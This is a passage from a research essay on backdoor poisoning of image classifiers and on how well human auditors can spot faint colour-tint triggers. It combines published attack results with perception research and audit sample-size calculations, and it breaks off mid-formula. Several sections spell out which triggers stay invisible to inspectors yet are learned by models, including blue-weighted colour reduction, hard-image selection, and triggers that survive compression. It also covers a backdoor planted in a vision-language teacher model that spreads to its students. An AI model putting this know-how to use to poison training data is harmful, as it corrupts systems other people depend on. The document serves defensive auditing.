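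The size of the shift would settle the matter, but neither the paper nor the *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) reports it, so there is no way to convert it to a ΔE. The appendix gives only the limits that the shifts had to respect: a PSNR of at least 20 dB, an SSIM of at least 0.9 and an LPIPS of at most 0.02. (It prints the first two the wrong way round, since SSIM cannot exceed 1.)

On its own, the PSNR limit would let an attacker add 44 units to one colour channel. On mid-grey, this is a calculated change of 19 CIELAB units for red, 25 for blue and 32 for green, while observers need a change of only about 2.2 to tell a picture from its original. SSIM barely responds to uniform shifts. The LPIPS limit is much stricter and probably kept the real shifts smaller, but an LPIPS score can't be converted into a colour difference, so the shifts could have been anything from subtle to glaring.

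### Natural colour variation also limits the model

Jiang and colleagues say that a model has difficulty learning a small colour shift. They do not report success rates for a range of shift sizes. A plausible reason for the difficulty is that clean photographs already vary in colour, which makes a slight tint hard for a model or a person to detect.

Suppose a model could detect the tint only from a photograph's average colour. Let T be the size of the tint and σ the standard deviation of the natural colour variation that the model cannot explain from the picture's content. To stay accurate on clean images, the model can mistake only a small share of them for tinted ones, say 1%. The attack success rate is then Φ(T/σ − 2.33), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

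The table compares this rate with the share of tinted images that an inspector would flag. As in the earlier calculation, the inspector has visual noise of 1 unit and 10% false alarms. The inspector also faces the same natural variation as the model. All the figures are calculated, and both values of σ are assumptions.

| Tint (colour difference) | Attack success, σ = 3 | Inspector flags, σ = 3 | Attack success, σ = 10 | Inspector flags, σ = 10 |
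|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 26% | 2% | 14% |
| 5 | 25% | 62% | 3% | 22% |
| 10 | 84% | 97% | 9% | 39% |
| 20 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 37% | 76% |
| 40 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% | Over 99% |

The inspector does better than the model here mainly because an audit can tolerate more false alarms. If both were limited to 1% false alarms, they would score almost the same. To reach the 97.6% success of Color Backdoor, the tint would have to be 4.3 times σ, or about 13 units in the first case and 43 in the second, which would be easy to notice.

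A real network, however, can use more than average colour. It may predict a scene's natural colours better than a person can, which would reduce σ. It also receives exact pixel values, so it could learn to respond to the gap that a uniform shift leaves at the bottom of the colour histogram, even when the shift is too faint for anyone to see.

The *Appendix for Color Backdoor* describes an experiment in which a trigger too faint to see may have worked. A small, uniform change in brightness produced attack success rates of 99.3% on handwritten digits and 99.6% on greyscale pictures of clothing. But those pictures have pure black backgrounds, so adding even one unit of brightness leaves hardly any pure black pixels, which gives the model an almost perfect clue. Photographs rarely offer such a clear clue. Nobody appears to have varied the strength of a uniform tint in photographs and measured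 both attack success and detection by people.

### Fewer colour levels

The evidence is better for BppAttack, which Wang, Zhai and Ma designed to reduce the number of colour levels. With the default 32 levels, rounding changes a pixel value by at most 4 units before the attack spreads the errors over neighbouring pixels. People performed at chance in one test of this trigger, and the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on all four datasets when every triggered image had the same target class. The success rate stayed high with 64 levels, where rounding changes a value by at most 2 units, but fell with 128 levels, where the maximum is 1 unit.

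A network can therefore learn colour changes that at least some observers cannot see. But the attacker in these experiments controlled the training. Because the changes were so small, the researchers found the trigger hard to teach by ordinary training and designed a special procedure. Even then, the attack had a low success rate when too few training steps used triggered images.

In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of trigger without controlling the training or changing the correct labels. With 2.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the 32-level version worked only 8.2% of the time. They then made the trigger stronger in some channels than in others. The last column gives their own view of whether the change was stealthy, which they illustrate with sample pictures.

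| Approximate levels of red, green and blue | Attack success rate | Judged stealthy |
|---|---|---|
| 32, 32, 32 | 8.2% | Yes |
| 255, 255, 12 | 60.0% | Yes |
| 255, 255, 8 | 68.6% | Yes |
| 24, 48, 8 | 76.6% | Yes |
| 255, 8, 255 | 72.2% | No |
| 8, 255, 255 | 84.1% | No |

The model learned the blue trigger less readily than an equally coarse red or green one, but the difference was modest, and an attacker could easily accept it for the better concealment. With 8 levels, neighbouring pixels can differ by about 32 units of blue. Only differences in lightness are visible in grain this fine, and on mid-grey a 32-unit step in blue changes lightness by a calculated 1.0 CIELAB unit, compared with 9.2 for the same step in green. Enlarging the picture makes the grain coarser and should make the blue easier to see, so the size at which inspectors view small images matters more for this trigger than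 for a tint.

The choice of images had an even larger effect than the choice of channel. At a poison rate of 1%, with randomly chosen images, the blue-only trigger worked 1.4% of the time and a version that altered all three channels worked 1.2%. When Wu and colleagues instead poisoned an equal number of images that a model finds hard to classify, using triggers that were no stronger, the best success rates rose to 82.5% and 83.9%. A trigger that fails in one experiment may therefore still work for an attacker who chooses images more carefully.

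This method of selection could also help an auditor. The chosen images tend to be unusual for their class, such as aeroplanes that look little like aeroplanes. An owner could train a model, find the images it often misclassifies and include more of them in the audit sample. If attackers select images this way, auditors would see more poisoned images for the same effort, although unusual images may also cause more false alarms.

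### Weak in training, strong in use

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how well a backdoor works when the attacker plants it with a faint trigger and activates it with a stronger one. They added a small black-and-white pattern to the corners of CIFAR-10 images by brightening some pixels and darkening others by 16, 32 or 64 units, rather than replacing them. They kept the labels correct and slightly distorted each whole image to make it harder to classify, so that the model would rely more on the pattern.

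When the researchers tested the dog class, the weaker patterns failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300, or 0.6% of the dataset. With 300 images, success rose as the strength went from 16 to 64 units, then stayed about the same up to full strength. They also tested all ten classes, training models on 16-unit patterns and activating the backdoor with full-strength ones. Wherever the weak pattern had worked more than 20% of the time, the strong one worked almost every time.

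A trigger described as "weak" here may still be visible. On a plain mid-grey background, a 16-unit pattern makes some neighbouring pixels differ in lightness by a calculated 12.5 CIELAB units, though a busy background could hide it. The distortion of the rest of the image, which averages up to about 5 units per pixel value, may also be visible. Turner and colleagues inspected the images themselves and thought they looked benign, but this is weaker evidence than a test with independent observers.

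The simple model of tints gives a similar result. If σ is 3, a model that has learned a 5-unit tint responds to 25% of images at that strength, but to 84% when the attacker doubles the tint. The attacker therefore needs only a tint strong enough for the model to begin learning it. If the 20% mark from the corner patterns also applied to tints, which is untested, the attacker would need about 4.5 units, roughly the effect of adding 8 units of blue to mid-grey. An inspector with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about 55% of such images. If σ were 10, the attacker would need about 15 units, and the inspector would flag about 58%.

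### Triggers that match the colours around them

Two papers from 2026 examine triggers whose colours suit the picture or the target class. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) edited black or white masks and sunglasses onto photographs of faces and trained models to misjudge hair colour. White accessories worked better when the target class was blond hair, and black ones when it was black hair. By their summary, a matching colour added about 3 to 7 percentage points to the success rate, although some differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

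The accessories were plainly visible, so the experiment is weak evidence about faint triggers. But it suggests that a colour typical of the target class can be easier for a model to learn. If the same is true of tints, an attacker might benefit from adding blue to pictures with a lot of sky, where inspectors would find it least surprising. The study used federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, so nobody could have audited all the images.

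Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, designed a trigger that partly copies the average colour of the area it covers and has a weaker texture on smooth backgrounds. They planted a backdoor in a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and used it to teach a student model. Images with the trigger made the student refuse to answer.

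The student learned nothing from the trigger until the poison rate passed a threshold. In one pair of models, the attack never worked at poison rates up to 7.5%, but it worked 73% of the time at 10% and 99% of the time at 12.5%. Across six pairs, the first successes came at rates between 2.5% and 12.5%. At a poison rate of 10%, a random sample of 100 images would contain ten with the trigger on average, so an auditor who spotted only a small share of them could still expose the attack.

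Fu and colleagues also planted a backdoor in the teacher model, using as the trigger a faint random texture over the whole image that can change a mid-grey pixel by only about 6 units. Students then acquired a weaker form of the backdoor from training images that contained no deliberate trigger. An audit of those images would have found nothing to flag, because the backdoor was in the teacher.

### Compression

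JPEG compression may not erase a faint colour trigger. When Jiang and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 test images at quality 75, the success rate of their uniform colour shift hardly changed, at 96.9%, while those of eight other attacks fell to between 9% and 50%. This test shows that the trigger can still activate an existing backdoor, but because they did not compress the training images, it doesn't show whether a model could learn the trigger from compressed ones.

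A tint can survive JPEG compression because JPEG divides an image into small blocks and records each block's average colour more precisely than its fine detail. Adding 8 units of blue moves one of the stored colour values by about 4 levels. At quality 75, the standard settings round a block's average in steps of only about 1.1 levels. A tint of 1 unit moves the value by half a level, so rounding would remove it from many blocks, though a trace might remain in the average over the whole image.

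Compressing the training set with JPEG should remove much of a trigger hidden in fine blue grain but leave a uniform tint almost intact. JPEG saves space by discarding fine colour detail because people see it poorly, and an attacker who hides a trigger in that detail relies on the same weakness. A program could also look for such grain directly, and Wang, Zhai and Ma suggest checking colour depth as a defence against their own attack.

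Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Can Attack*, used the ordinary artefacts of JPEG compression as the trigger. When they poisoned about 50 images in CIFAR-10 and gave them false labels, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time at quality 30, and less often at higher quality. With correct labels, it reached a similar rate at quality 30 when they poisoned 10% of the target class. They argue that the artefacts are invisible because compression is designed to preserve a picture's appearance, but compression at quality 30 often leaves visible blocks and blur.

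Visibility may not matter much in this case, because badly compressed pictures are common and an inspector who notices the artefacts has no reason to be suspicious. The owner could instead save every training image at the same low quality. Clean images would then have similar artefacts, which would weaken the link between artefacts and label, but the whole dataset would lose detail.

### Colour augmentation

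Many training procedures randomly alter images so that a model learns to ignore irrelevant differences. Crops and flips made the one-corner version of Turner and colleagues' pattern almost useless, but they cannot remove a tint that covers the whole picture, so random colour changes are a more natural defence against one.

When Jiang and colleagues varied hue and saturation by up to 30% during training, their attack still worked 82% to 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the colour space of the shift. The researchers attribute this to the large difference between clean and triggered colours, an advantage that a faint tint would not have.

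Their augmentation was also fairly mild for this purpose. Changing the hue or saturation of a neutral grey has no effect, so a clean grey road stays grey while a tinted one keeps some colour. Adding a random colour shift to each training image would make the two harder to tell apart. Jiang and colleagues applied random shifts only to test images. These shifts stopped the attack when they happened to cancel the trigger, but otherwise had little effect or even helped it.

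Jiang, Li and colleagues add other defences in the journal version of their work, *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations* (2024). These include turning images grey and then recolouring them with software. With the usual conversion weights, adding 8 units of blue would raise brightness by about 0.9 units, while adding 8 of green would raise it by about 4.7. Greyscaling would therefore remove most of a blue tint, which inspectors are most likely to miss, but leave more than half of a green one.

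### Which triggers a model can learn but people cannot see

When a uniform tint is added to varied photographs, the faintest tint a model can learn is probably close to the faintest a prepared inspector can detect, mainly because both have to separate the tint from natural colour. This would be wrong if networks learn mainly from exact pixel values. A simple experiment could test that by training models on tints of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, then showing the same images to observers. Until someone does this, it remains unproven whether an invisible tint can make an effective backdoor.

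The evidence that networks can learn triggers people cannot see is much stronger for fine patterns. Networks learned a reduction in colour levels that observers in one test could not see, but only when the attacker controlled the training. The blue-weighted versions worked without that control, but nobody has tested whether observers can see them under audit conditions. Triggers that do not depend on colour can need even fewer poisoned images. Wu and colleagues report a 96% success rate after poisoning two CIFAR-10 images with Narcissus, which they class as an invisible attack. A colour audit offers almost no protection against such a trigger.

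## How well inspectors do when poisoned images are rare

Inspectors who can see a tint may still have to look through hundreds of clean photographs before they reach one that has it. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when both are equally visible, which is called the low-prevalence effect. If this effect applies to audits, hit rates from tests in which half the images are poisoned will overstate the share of poisoned images that inspectors catch in a dataset where only 1% are poisoned.

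### Searches for rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that Wolfe's observers missed 7% of the targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar experiment with guns and knives in X-ray images. Volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

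Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011), radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers slipped into their clinical work, but 12% of the same cases when half the images showed cancer.

People may do even worse when a target is extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The two groups contained different items, so some of the gap could be because the rarer ones were harder to see. The result is still worrying for audits, because some attacks need a poison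 rate of only 0.01%.

Two common explanations for the effect are that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and that they demand more evidence before saying a target is present. Stopping early should matter less for a uniform tint, because the tint is in every part of the picture. Demanding more evidence, which is a rise in the criterion, c, could affect any judgement. If sensitivity stayed the same in the 2005 experiment, the increase in misses from 7% to 30% would correspond to a calculated rise of 0.95 in c.

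### The 2026 meta-analysis

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a search task with targets in 40% to 60% of trials and one with targets in 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, observers shifted strongly towards answering "absent" (g = −1.80), but their sensitivity did not reliably change (g = 0.13, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.37).

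The 1.80 in this analysis is a Hedges' g, a difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, so it can't be added directly to an inspector's criterion, c. If observers' criteria had a standard deviation of 0.3, a g of 1.80 would mean a shift of 0.54 in c, and a standard deviation of 0.6 would make the shift 1.08.

The average may also be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and this pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.013). This can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely cause. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications lacked the necessary data.

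The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. The 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from −3.50 to −0.10, so almost any similar experiment should find some shift towards caution. But most of the rare-target conditions had a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few were below 1%, the range in which many poisoned datasets would fall.

### Inspectors without an answer key

Many of these experiments gave observers feedback after each trial on whether they were right. Auditors cannot get this feedback on images from the dataset, because nobody knows which ones are poisoned. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who checked identity cards, makes the same point about fake IDs, noting that a human screener would be unnecessary if the truth were known.

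Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was much larger, by 0.97 in units of g, when observers received feedback after every trial. Summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of their effect came from one publication. Immediate feedback probably has this effect because most errors are false alarms when targets are rare, and people who keep hearing about false alarms flag less to avoid them.

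Without feedback, the criterion can move the other way. *Prevalence induced concept change* (Levari, 2018) describes an experiment in which people judged whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had previously excluded. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that feedback could reverse the direction of the shift. Someone who repeatedly answers "no" without feedback may start to suspect that they are answering "no" because they are making mistakes rather than because targets are rare.

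The opposite shift is harder to find in more realistic images. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 medical professionals sorted pictures of white blood cells, one at a time, into normal and abnormal. Abnormal cells made up half of the pictures at first and 20% later. With feedback, the criterion rose by about 0.59 among novices and 0.26 among professionals, calculated from the study's regression results. Among novices who had not yet received any feedback, it fell slightly, from 0.04 to −0.09, which could easily be chance.

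*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) found much the same in a larger study, in which 803 people used an app to sort pictures of skin cancers and harmless moles. When 20% of the pictures showed cancer instead of 50%, people who got feedback became less willing to call a picture cancer. People who got no feedback hardly changed, with an average criterion of 0.31 at 20% and 0.34 at 50%.

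### Which way an auditor's criterion would move

An audit for tints resembles the dot experiment in that inspectors judge colours one image at a time, nobody corrects them, and they have no fixed standard for "too red". According to the 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, people most reliably start to flag more under these conditions if they also do not know how rare the targets are.

However, auditors will usually expect most of a dataset to be clean. The radiologists in the clinical study had no immediate feedback either, but they knew that cancer was rare. The professionals in the blood-cell experiment were cautious from the start, perhaps because of similar experience at work. Follow-up could also make auditors more cautious about flagging images. If colleagues investigate the flagged images and report that nearly all are clean, auditors learn about their false alarms but not about the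 poisoned images they missed.

A shift towards caution therefore seems more likely, but the evidence is indirect. The table shows how shifts of various sizes would affect the inspector from the earlier example, who flags 60% of tinted images and 10% of clean ones. The percentages are calculated assuming d′ stays at about 1.5.

| Change in criterion | Source of the shift | Tinted images flagged | Clean images flagged |
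|---|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | Novices sorting cells without feedback | 65% | 12% |
| 0 | No shift | 60% | 10% |
| +0.26 | Professionals sorting cells with feedback | 50% | 6% |
| +0.59 | Novices sorting cells with feedback | 37% | 3% |
| +0.95 | Calculated from the 2005 baggage experiment | 24% | 1% |

An auditor could use planted images to measure the combined effect of these influences without having to predict its direction. But planting images also makes tinted images more common. In the earlier example, 200 planted images among 1,600 raise the tinted share from about 1% to 13%. The measured hit rate would therefore apply to that audit, not to an inspection without planted images.

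### From finding objects to judging colour

Nobody appears to have tested how rarity affects people's ability to detect a uniform tint in photographs. Most of the evidence on rarity comes from searches for a letter, a weapon or a tumour, where people can miss the target because they don't look in the right place. The experiments with dots, cells and skin lesions are a better guide because people judged one item at a time. The comparison is still limited, because experts can learn the correct classification of a cell, but a reddish photograph may be poisoned or may just show a sunset.

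Colour judgements can also depend on the range of colours shown. Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026), in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, had people sort coloured blocks in a fast-moving game by striking each with whichever of two coloured sabres matched it better. Neighbouring colours were 1.2 to 1.5 just-noticeable differences apart. When the researchers replaced a colour at one end of the range with a new one at the other, the border between the two responses moved about half as far as the centre of the range did. This happened even when both responses were equally common and when all the colours were shades of green.

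An inspector's idea of a normal photograph might shift in the same way. After a run of warm evening scenes, a slight red tint could look ordinary. Planted images with strong tints might also make faint tints seem acceptable by comparison, so auditors should probably include many planted images with tints close to the detection limit. But the game required a decision about every 1.1 seconds, and slower judgements might be more stable.

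### Planted targets and practice blocks

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding known targets helps people find the real ones. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the real trials. The researchers then mixed 50 extra trials, all with targets, into 150 real ones. The share of real targets that students found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, with no significant increase in false alarms.

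When all the extra trials contained one letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the more common planted letter; their criterion for recognising a target did not measurably change. A uniform tint gives inspectors no particular place to look, so the benefit may not carry over to tints. Even if it does, planting red tints might not help inspectors notice blue ones.

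*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that added short bursts of frequent targets to a search for rare ones. Weapons appeared in 2% of the 1,000 main trials. The researchers added ten blocks of 40 trials with feedback, in which half the trials contained weapons. People's miss rate was then no higher in the rare-target trials than in the frequent-target ones, but false alarms increased and d′ stayed about the same. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), this was the only one of the study's seven methods that increased detection of rare targets.

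This remedy should suit colour judgements better because it changes the criterion. It adds 400 trials for every 1,000 real ones, and it is unclear how often inspectors would need a burst. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the effect wore off within a few dozen trials. But in Wolfe's skin-lesion study, feedback in one block affected the second half of the next 80-image block as strongly as the first. An audit could begin with a practice block in which half the images are tinted and inspectors are told the correct answers. Practising on a realistic mix with few tinted images would probably make them more reluctant to report a tint.

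### Second inspectors and inserted targets

Breast-screening services often have two people read each image. Chen and Howe compared this with a plan with the same workload, in which one person reads each image and many extra images with known tumours replace the second reading. Under double reading, a third person settled disagreements, and 4% of the images contained a tumour. The extra images raised that share to 44%.

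When the targets were fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, the inserted images led to more hits but almost tripled the false-alarm rate, to about 20%. Sensitivity was about the same under both plans. The comparison involved only seven pairs of initial readers, all without medical training, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial because of the many false alarms. An audit could tolerate more of them, since each leads to a check of a photograph rather than medical tests. But a 20% false-alarm rate would still mean 200 checks for every 1,000 clean images.

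The benefit of double reading is uncertain. Kunar and colleagues list it among the methods that help, while Becker and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Much depends on whether the two inspectors miss the same images. Suppose each flags 37% of tinted images and 3% of clean ones, and the auditor investigates any image that either of them flags. If their errors were independent, together they would catch about 60% of tinted images, with false alarms on about 6% of clean ones. The second inspector would add nothing if both always flagged the same images.

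### Motivation, selection and the question inspectors answer

Kunar and colleagues tried to make participants more willing to report a cancer by falsely telling them that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed only 20%. Participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their d′ did not reliably change. Emphasising the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, without deception. An auditor could similarly explain to inspectors what damage a poisoned image can do.

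Choosing better inspectors may also improve sensitivity. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that five measures, including visual memory, sustained attention and performance with frequent targets, explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare letters. A test with faint tints would be more relevant to a colour audit. It could use frequent targets to save time, since people who did well with frequent letters tended to do well with rare ones (correlation 0.67).

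Alternatively, inspectors could pick the most suspicious photograph in each grid of 25, and someone else could decide whether it is poisoned by comparing it with the original. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item most like the target on every trial, whether or not a target was there. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned in a later study that also asked people whether the item they had picked was really a target.

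## How many poisoned images an audit of a given size would catch

An audit catches a poisoned image only if the image is in the sample and the inspector flags it. A random sample of n images from a dataset with poison rate r contains nr poisoned images on average. An inspector with hit rate h flags a fraction h of these on average, so the expected number of catches is nrh.

The running example is a dataset of 50,000 images and the cautious inspector from earlier (d′ = 1, c = 1), who flags 31% of poisoned images and 6.7% of clean ones. In a sample of 300 images with a poison rate of 5%, this inspector would see 15 poisoned images on average and flag 4.6 of them. At a poison rate of 1%, the inspector would flag only 0.9 poisoned images on average.

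### The chance of at least one hit

Each image in the sample has a probability rh of being both poisoned and flagged. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − rh)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned image, (1 − rh)ⁿ must equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − rh). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − rh) is close to −rh when rh is small, the sample needed is roughly 3/(rh) images.

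The table gives calculated sample sizes for three inspectors, all with c = 1. The hours are based on ten seconds per image, which is about how long participants took to rate altered photographs in the study by Fazlija and colleagues.

| Inspector | Poison rate | Images needed | Hours | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (d′ = 2, h = 50%, f = 2.3%) | 5% | 119 | 0.3 | 3 |
| | 1% | 598 | 1.7 | 13 |
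| | 0.1% | 5,990 | 17 | 136 |
| Running example (d′ = 1, h = 31%, f = 6.7%) | 5% | 193 | 0.5 | 12 |
| | 1% | 970 | 2.7 | 64 |
| | 0.1% | 9,708 | 27 | 648 |
| Near chance (d′ = 0.2, h = 18%, f = 14%) | 5% | 325 | 0.9 | 42 |
| | 1% | 1,627 | 4.5 | 219 |
| | 0.1% | 16,275 | 45 | 2,206 |

The pace could easily be slower. In Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), a project at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, professional inspectors took about a minute to judge each small metal part. At that speed, 970 images would take about 16 hours.

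The poison rate affects the required sample size much more than the inspector's skill does. Lowering the rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the sample by about 50, while replacing the sharp inspector with the one near chance less than triples it. But these figures overstate the near-chance inspector's skill, because most of their hits are luck. At a poison rate of 5%, someone who flagged 16% of images without looking at them would also have a 95% chance of at least one hit after 377 images.

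The hit rate is also uncertain. Inspectors tend to become more cautious when targets are rare, and if c rose from 1 to 1.5, the sample needed at a 1% poison rate would grow from 970 images to 1,887. Uncertainty about how visible the trigger is also increases the sample needed. If h is equally likely to be 10% or 52%, it still averages 31%, but a sample of 970 has only an 81% chance of producing a hit, because the extra hits on the more visible trigger don't make up for the failures on the fainter one.

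### Samples that are a large part of the dataset

The formula above assumes that the poisoned share stays the same after each draw, as if the auditor put every image back. An actual audit draws without replacement. If D of the N images in the dataset are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains exactly y of them follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(y) = C(D, y) · C(N − D, n − y) / C(N, n),

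where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The inspector misses all y of them with probability (1 − h)^y. Adding up the cases gives

P(no hits) = Σ P(y)(1 − h)^y ≈ (1 − hn/N)^D.

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the running example has 50 poisoned images, and the correction reduces the sample needed from 9,708 to about 9,420. At 1% it reduces the sample by only two images, so the correction rarely matters for a small sample.

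The chance h that an inspector flags a poisoned image matters more when the auditor inspects every image. If D images are poisoned, the chance of missing all of them is then (1 − h)^D. With h = 31%, this stays above 5% unless at least nine images are poisoned. Wu and colleagues' smallest attack poisoned just two CIFAR-10 images, though not with a tint. If a tint worked with two images, an inspector who spent 139 hours looking at all 50,000 images would have a 52% chance of flagging at least one of the poisoned ones.

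Veterinary researchers use the same calculation when testing a shipment of animals for disease. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies it to salamanders, using Cameron and Baldock's extension to account for healthy animals that test positive. An audit needs that extension too, because the inspector also flags clean images.

### Hits among false alarms

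An auditor counts flags and does not know which of them are hits. The inspector flags each sampled image with probability

q = rh + (1 − r)f,

which has the same form as the equation in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* for a survey with an imperfect test. With 300 images and a poison rate of 5%, the running example produces 4.6 hits and 19.0 false alarms on average, or 23.7 flags in total. A clean dataset would produce 20.0. The standard deviation of that number is 4.3, so the poisoning adds less than one standard deviation.

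To raise the alarm over at most 5% of clean datasets, the auditor would have to set the threshold at 28 flags. The poisoned dataset would reach that threshold only about 20% of the time, even though the inspector is 99% likely to flag at least one poisoned image.

More images make the excess easier to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm over a clean dataset, the auditor needs approximately

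n = [(1.645√(f(1 − f)) + 0.842√(q(1 − q))) / (r(h − f))]².

The numerator is 0.638 and the denominator is 0.0121. Squaring their ratio gives an n of about 2,800 images, or nearly eight hours of work. That is over 14 times the 193 images needed to be likely to find a poisoned one. At a poison rate of 1%, the formula gives 66,700 images, more than the dataset contains.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the false-alarm rate exactly. An inspector whose true rate was 8.0% instead of 6.7% would flag about 224 of 2,800 clean images, slightly more than the 221 that the inspector in the running example would flag if 5% of the dataset were poisoned. An error of just over one percentage point could therefore hide the attack or make a clean dataset look poisoned. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, on a parasite that infects pigs and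 people, similarly warns that health officials may declare an infected region free of disease if they assume more false positives than their test produces.

The auditor can estimate f from clean control images, but the estimate has to be precise. With equal numbers of control and suspect images, the test needs about 5,700 of each, and the inspector would take about 32 hours to judge all 11,400. The 400 controls in the earlier example would be far too few for this, although they are enough to notice an inspector who flags almost everything.

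### What follow-up adds

Following up flagged images avoids most of this difficulty. If the auditor can find the original of a flagged photograph and prove that someone tinted the flagged copy, one confirmed image is enough, and the sample sizes in the first table apply. If the auditor can confirm only a share v of the poisoned images followed up, the effective hit rate is hv. With v = 80%, the sample needed at a 1% poison rate rises from 970 to 1,213.

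How cautious the inspector should be depends on how long each follow-up check takes. At c = 0, the same inspector needs only 432 images for a 95% chance of a hit at a 1% poison rate, but raises 132 false alarms, compared with 64 at c = 1. If each check takes five minutes, inspection and checks together take about 12 hours at c = 0 and 8 hours at c = 1. If each check takes one minute, c = 0 is slightly faster.

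Suppose an auditor checks 970 images, follows up every flag and confirms none. If h = 31% and the follow-up never misses a poisoned image, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the poison rate is below 1%. An attack below that rate remains possible. According to *Review of state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, certainty would require a perfect test of every animal in a population. The same is true of images in a dataset.

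### Counting flags by label

Poisoned images usually share a label, so an auditor can learn more by counting flags separately for each label. Suppose an attacker tints 250 images from each of ten classes of 5,000 and labels all 2,500 "speed limit". That label now covers 7,250 images, of which 34% are poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. The other nine labels contain no poisoned images.

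A random sample of 300 would include about 44 images labelled "speed limit". The inspector would flag 6.5 of them on average, compared with 2.9 if they were all clean. The excess is the same 3.6 flags as before, but it is now 2.2 standard deviations instead of 0.8, because the count no longer includes false alarms from the other labels.

An auditor does not know the target label in advance and has to test all ten, which makes a false alarm more likely. A stricter cut-off corrects for this. For example, an auditor could inspect 170 images from each label and investigate any label with at least 22 flags. By calculation, this plan has about an 80% chance of exposing the poisoned label and less than a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a clean dataset. It uses 1,700 images instead of 2,800. Most of the poisoned images in this example would also have visibly wrong labels, so the real advantage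 should be larger.

The saving is greater in the earlier clean-label example, where 1% of all images but 10% of those in the target class are poisoned. A similar test needs about 1,340 images per label, or 13,400 in total, compared with 66,700 without separate counts for each label.

Sampling equal numbers of images from each label finds the first poisoned image hardly any faster than random sampling. In the clean-label example, the auditor needs 96 images from the poisoned class for a 95% chance of finding one. Drawing that many from all ten classes takes 960 images, barely fewer than the 970 in a random sample. Sampling by label has a large advantage only if the auditor has a reason to suspect one label, such as the one that would be most useful to an attacker. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a similar practice, risk-based sampling,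 which concentrates tests on the groups of animals most likely to be infected.

Sampling small classes separately also makes their poisoned images easier to find. If 40 of the 200 images in a small class are poisoned, an auditor sampling at random from the whole dataset would need to check about 11,700 images for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. An auditor who sampled that class separately would need to check fewer than 50.

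Comparing labels can mislead because auditors will flag clean photographs of some subjects, such as beaches at sunset, more often than clean photographs of others, such as office chairs. The auditor therefore needs control images from every label, or at least from any label that looks suspicious.

### Two inspectors with similar blind spots

A second inspector adds little if both miss the same images. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* simulates pairs of mammogram readers with separate terms for readers and cases. The case terms account for the fact that an image that is hard for one reader tends to be hard for the other.

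Let ρ be the correlation between two equally good inspectors' answers on poisoned images. The chance that both miss a poisoned image is

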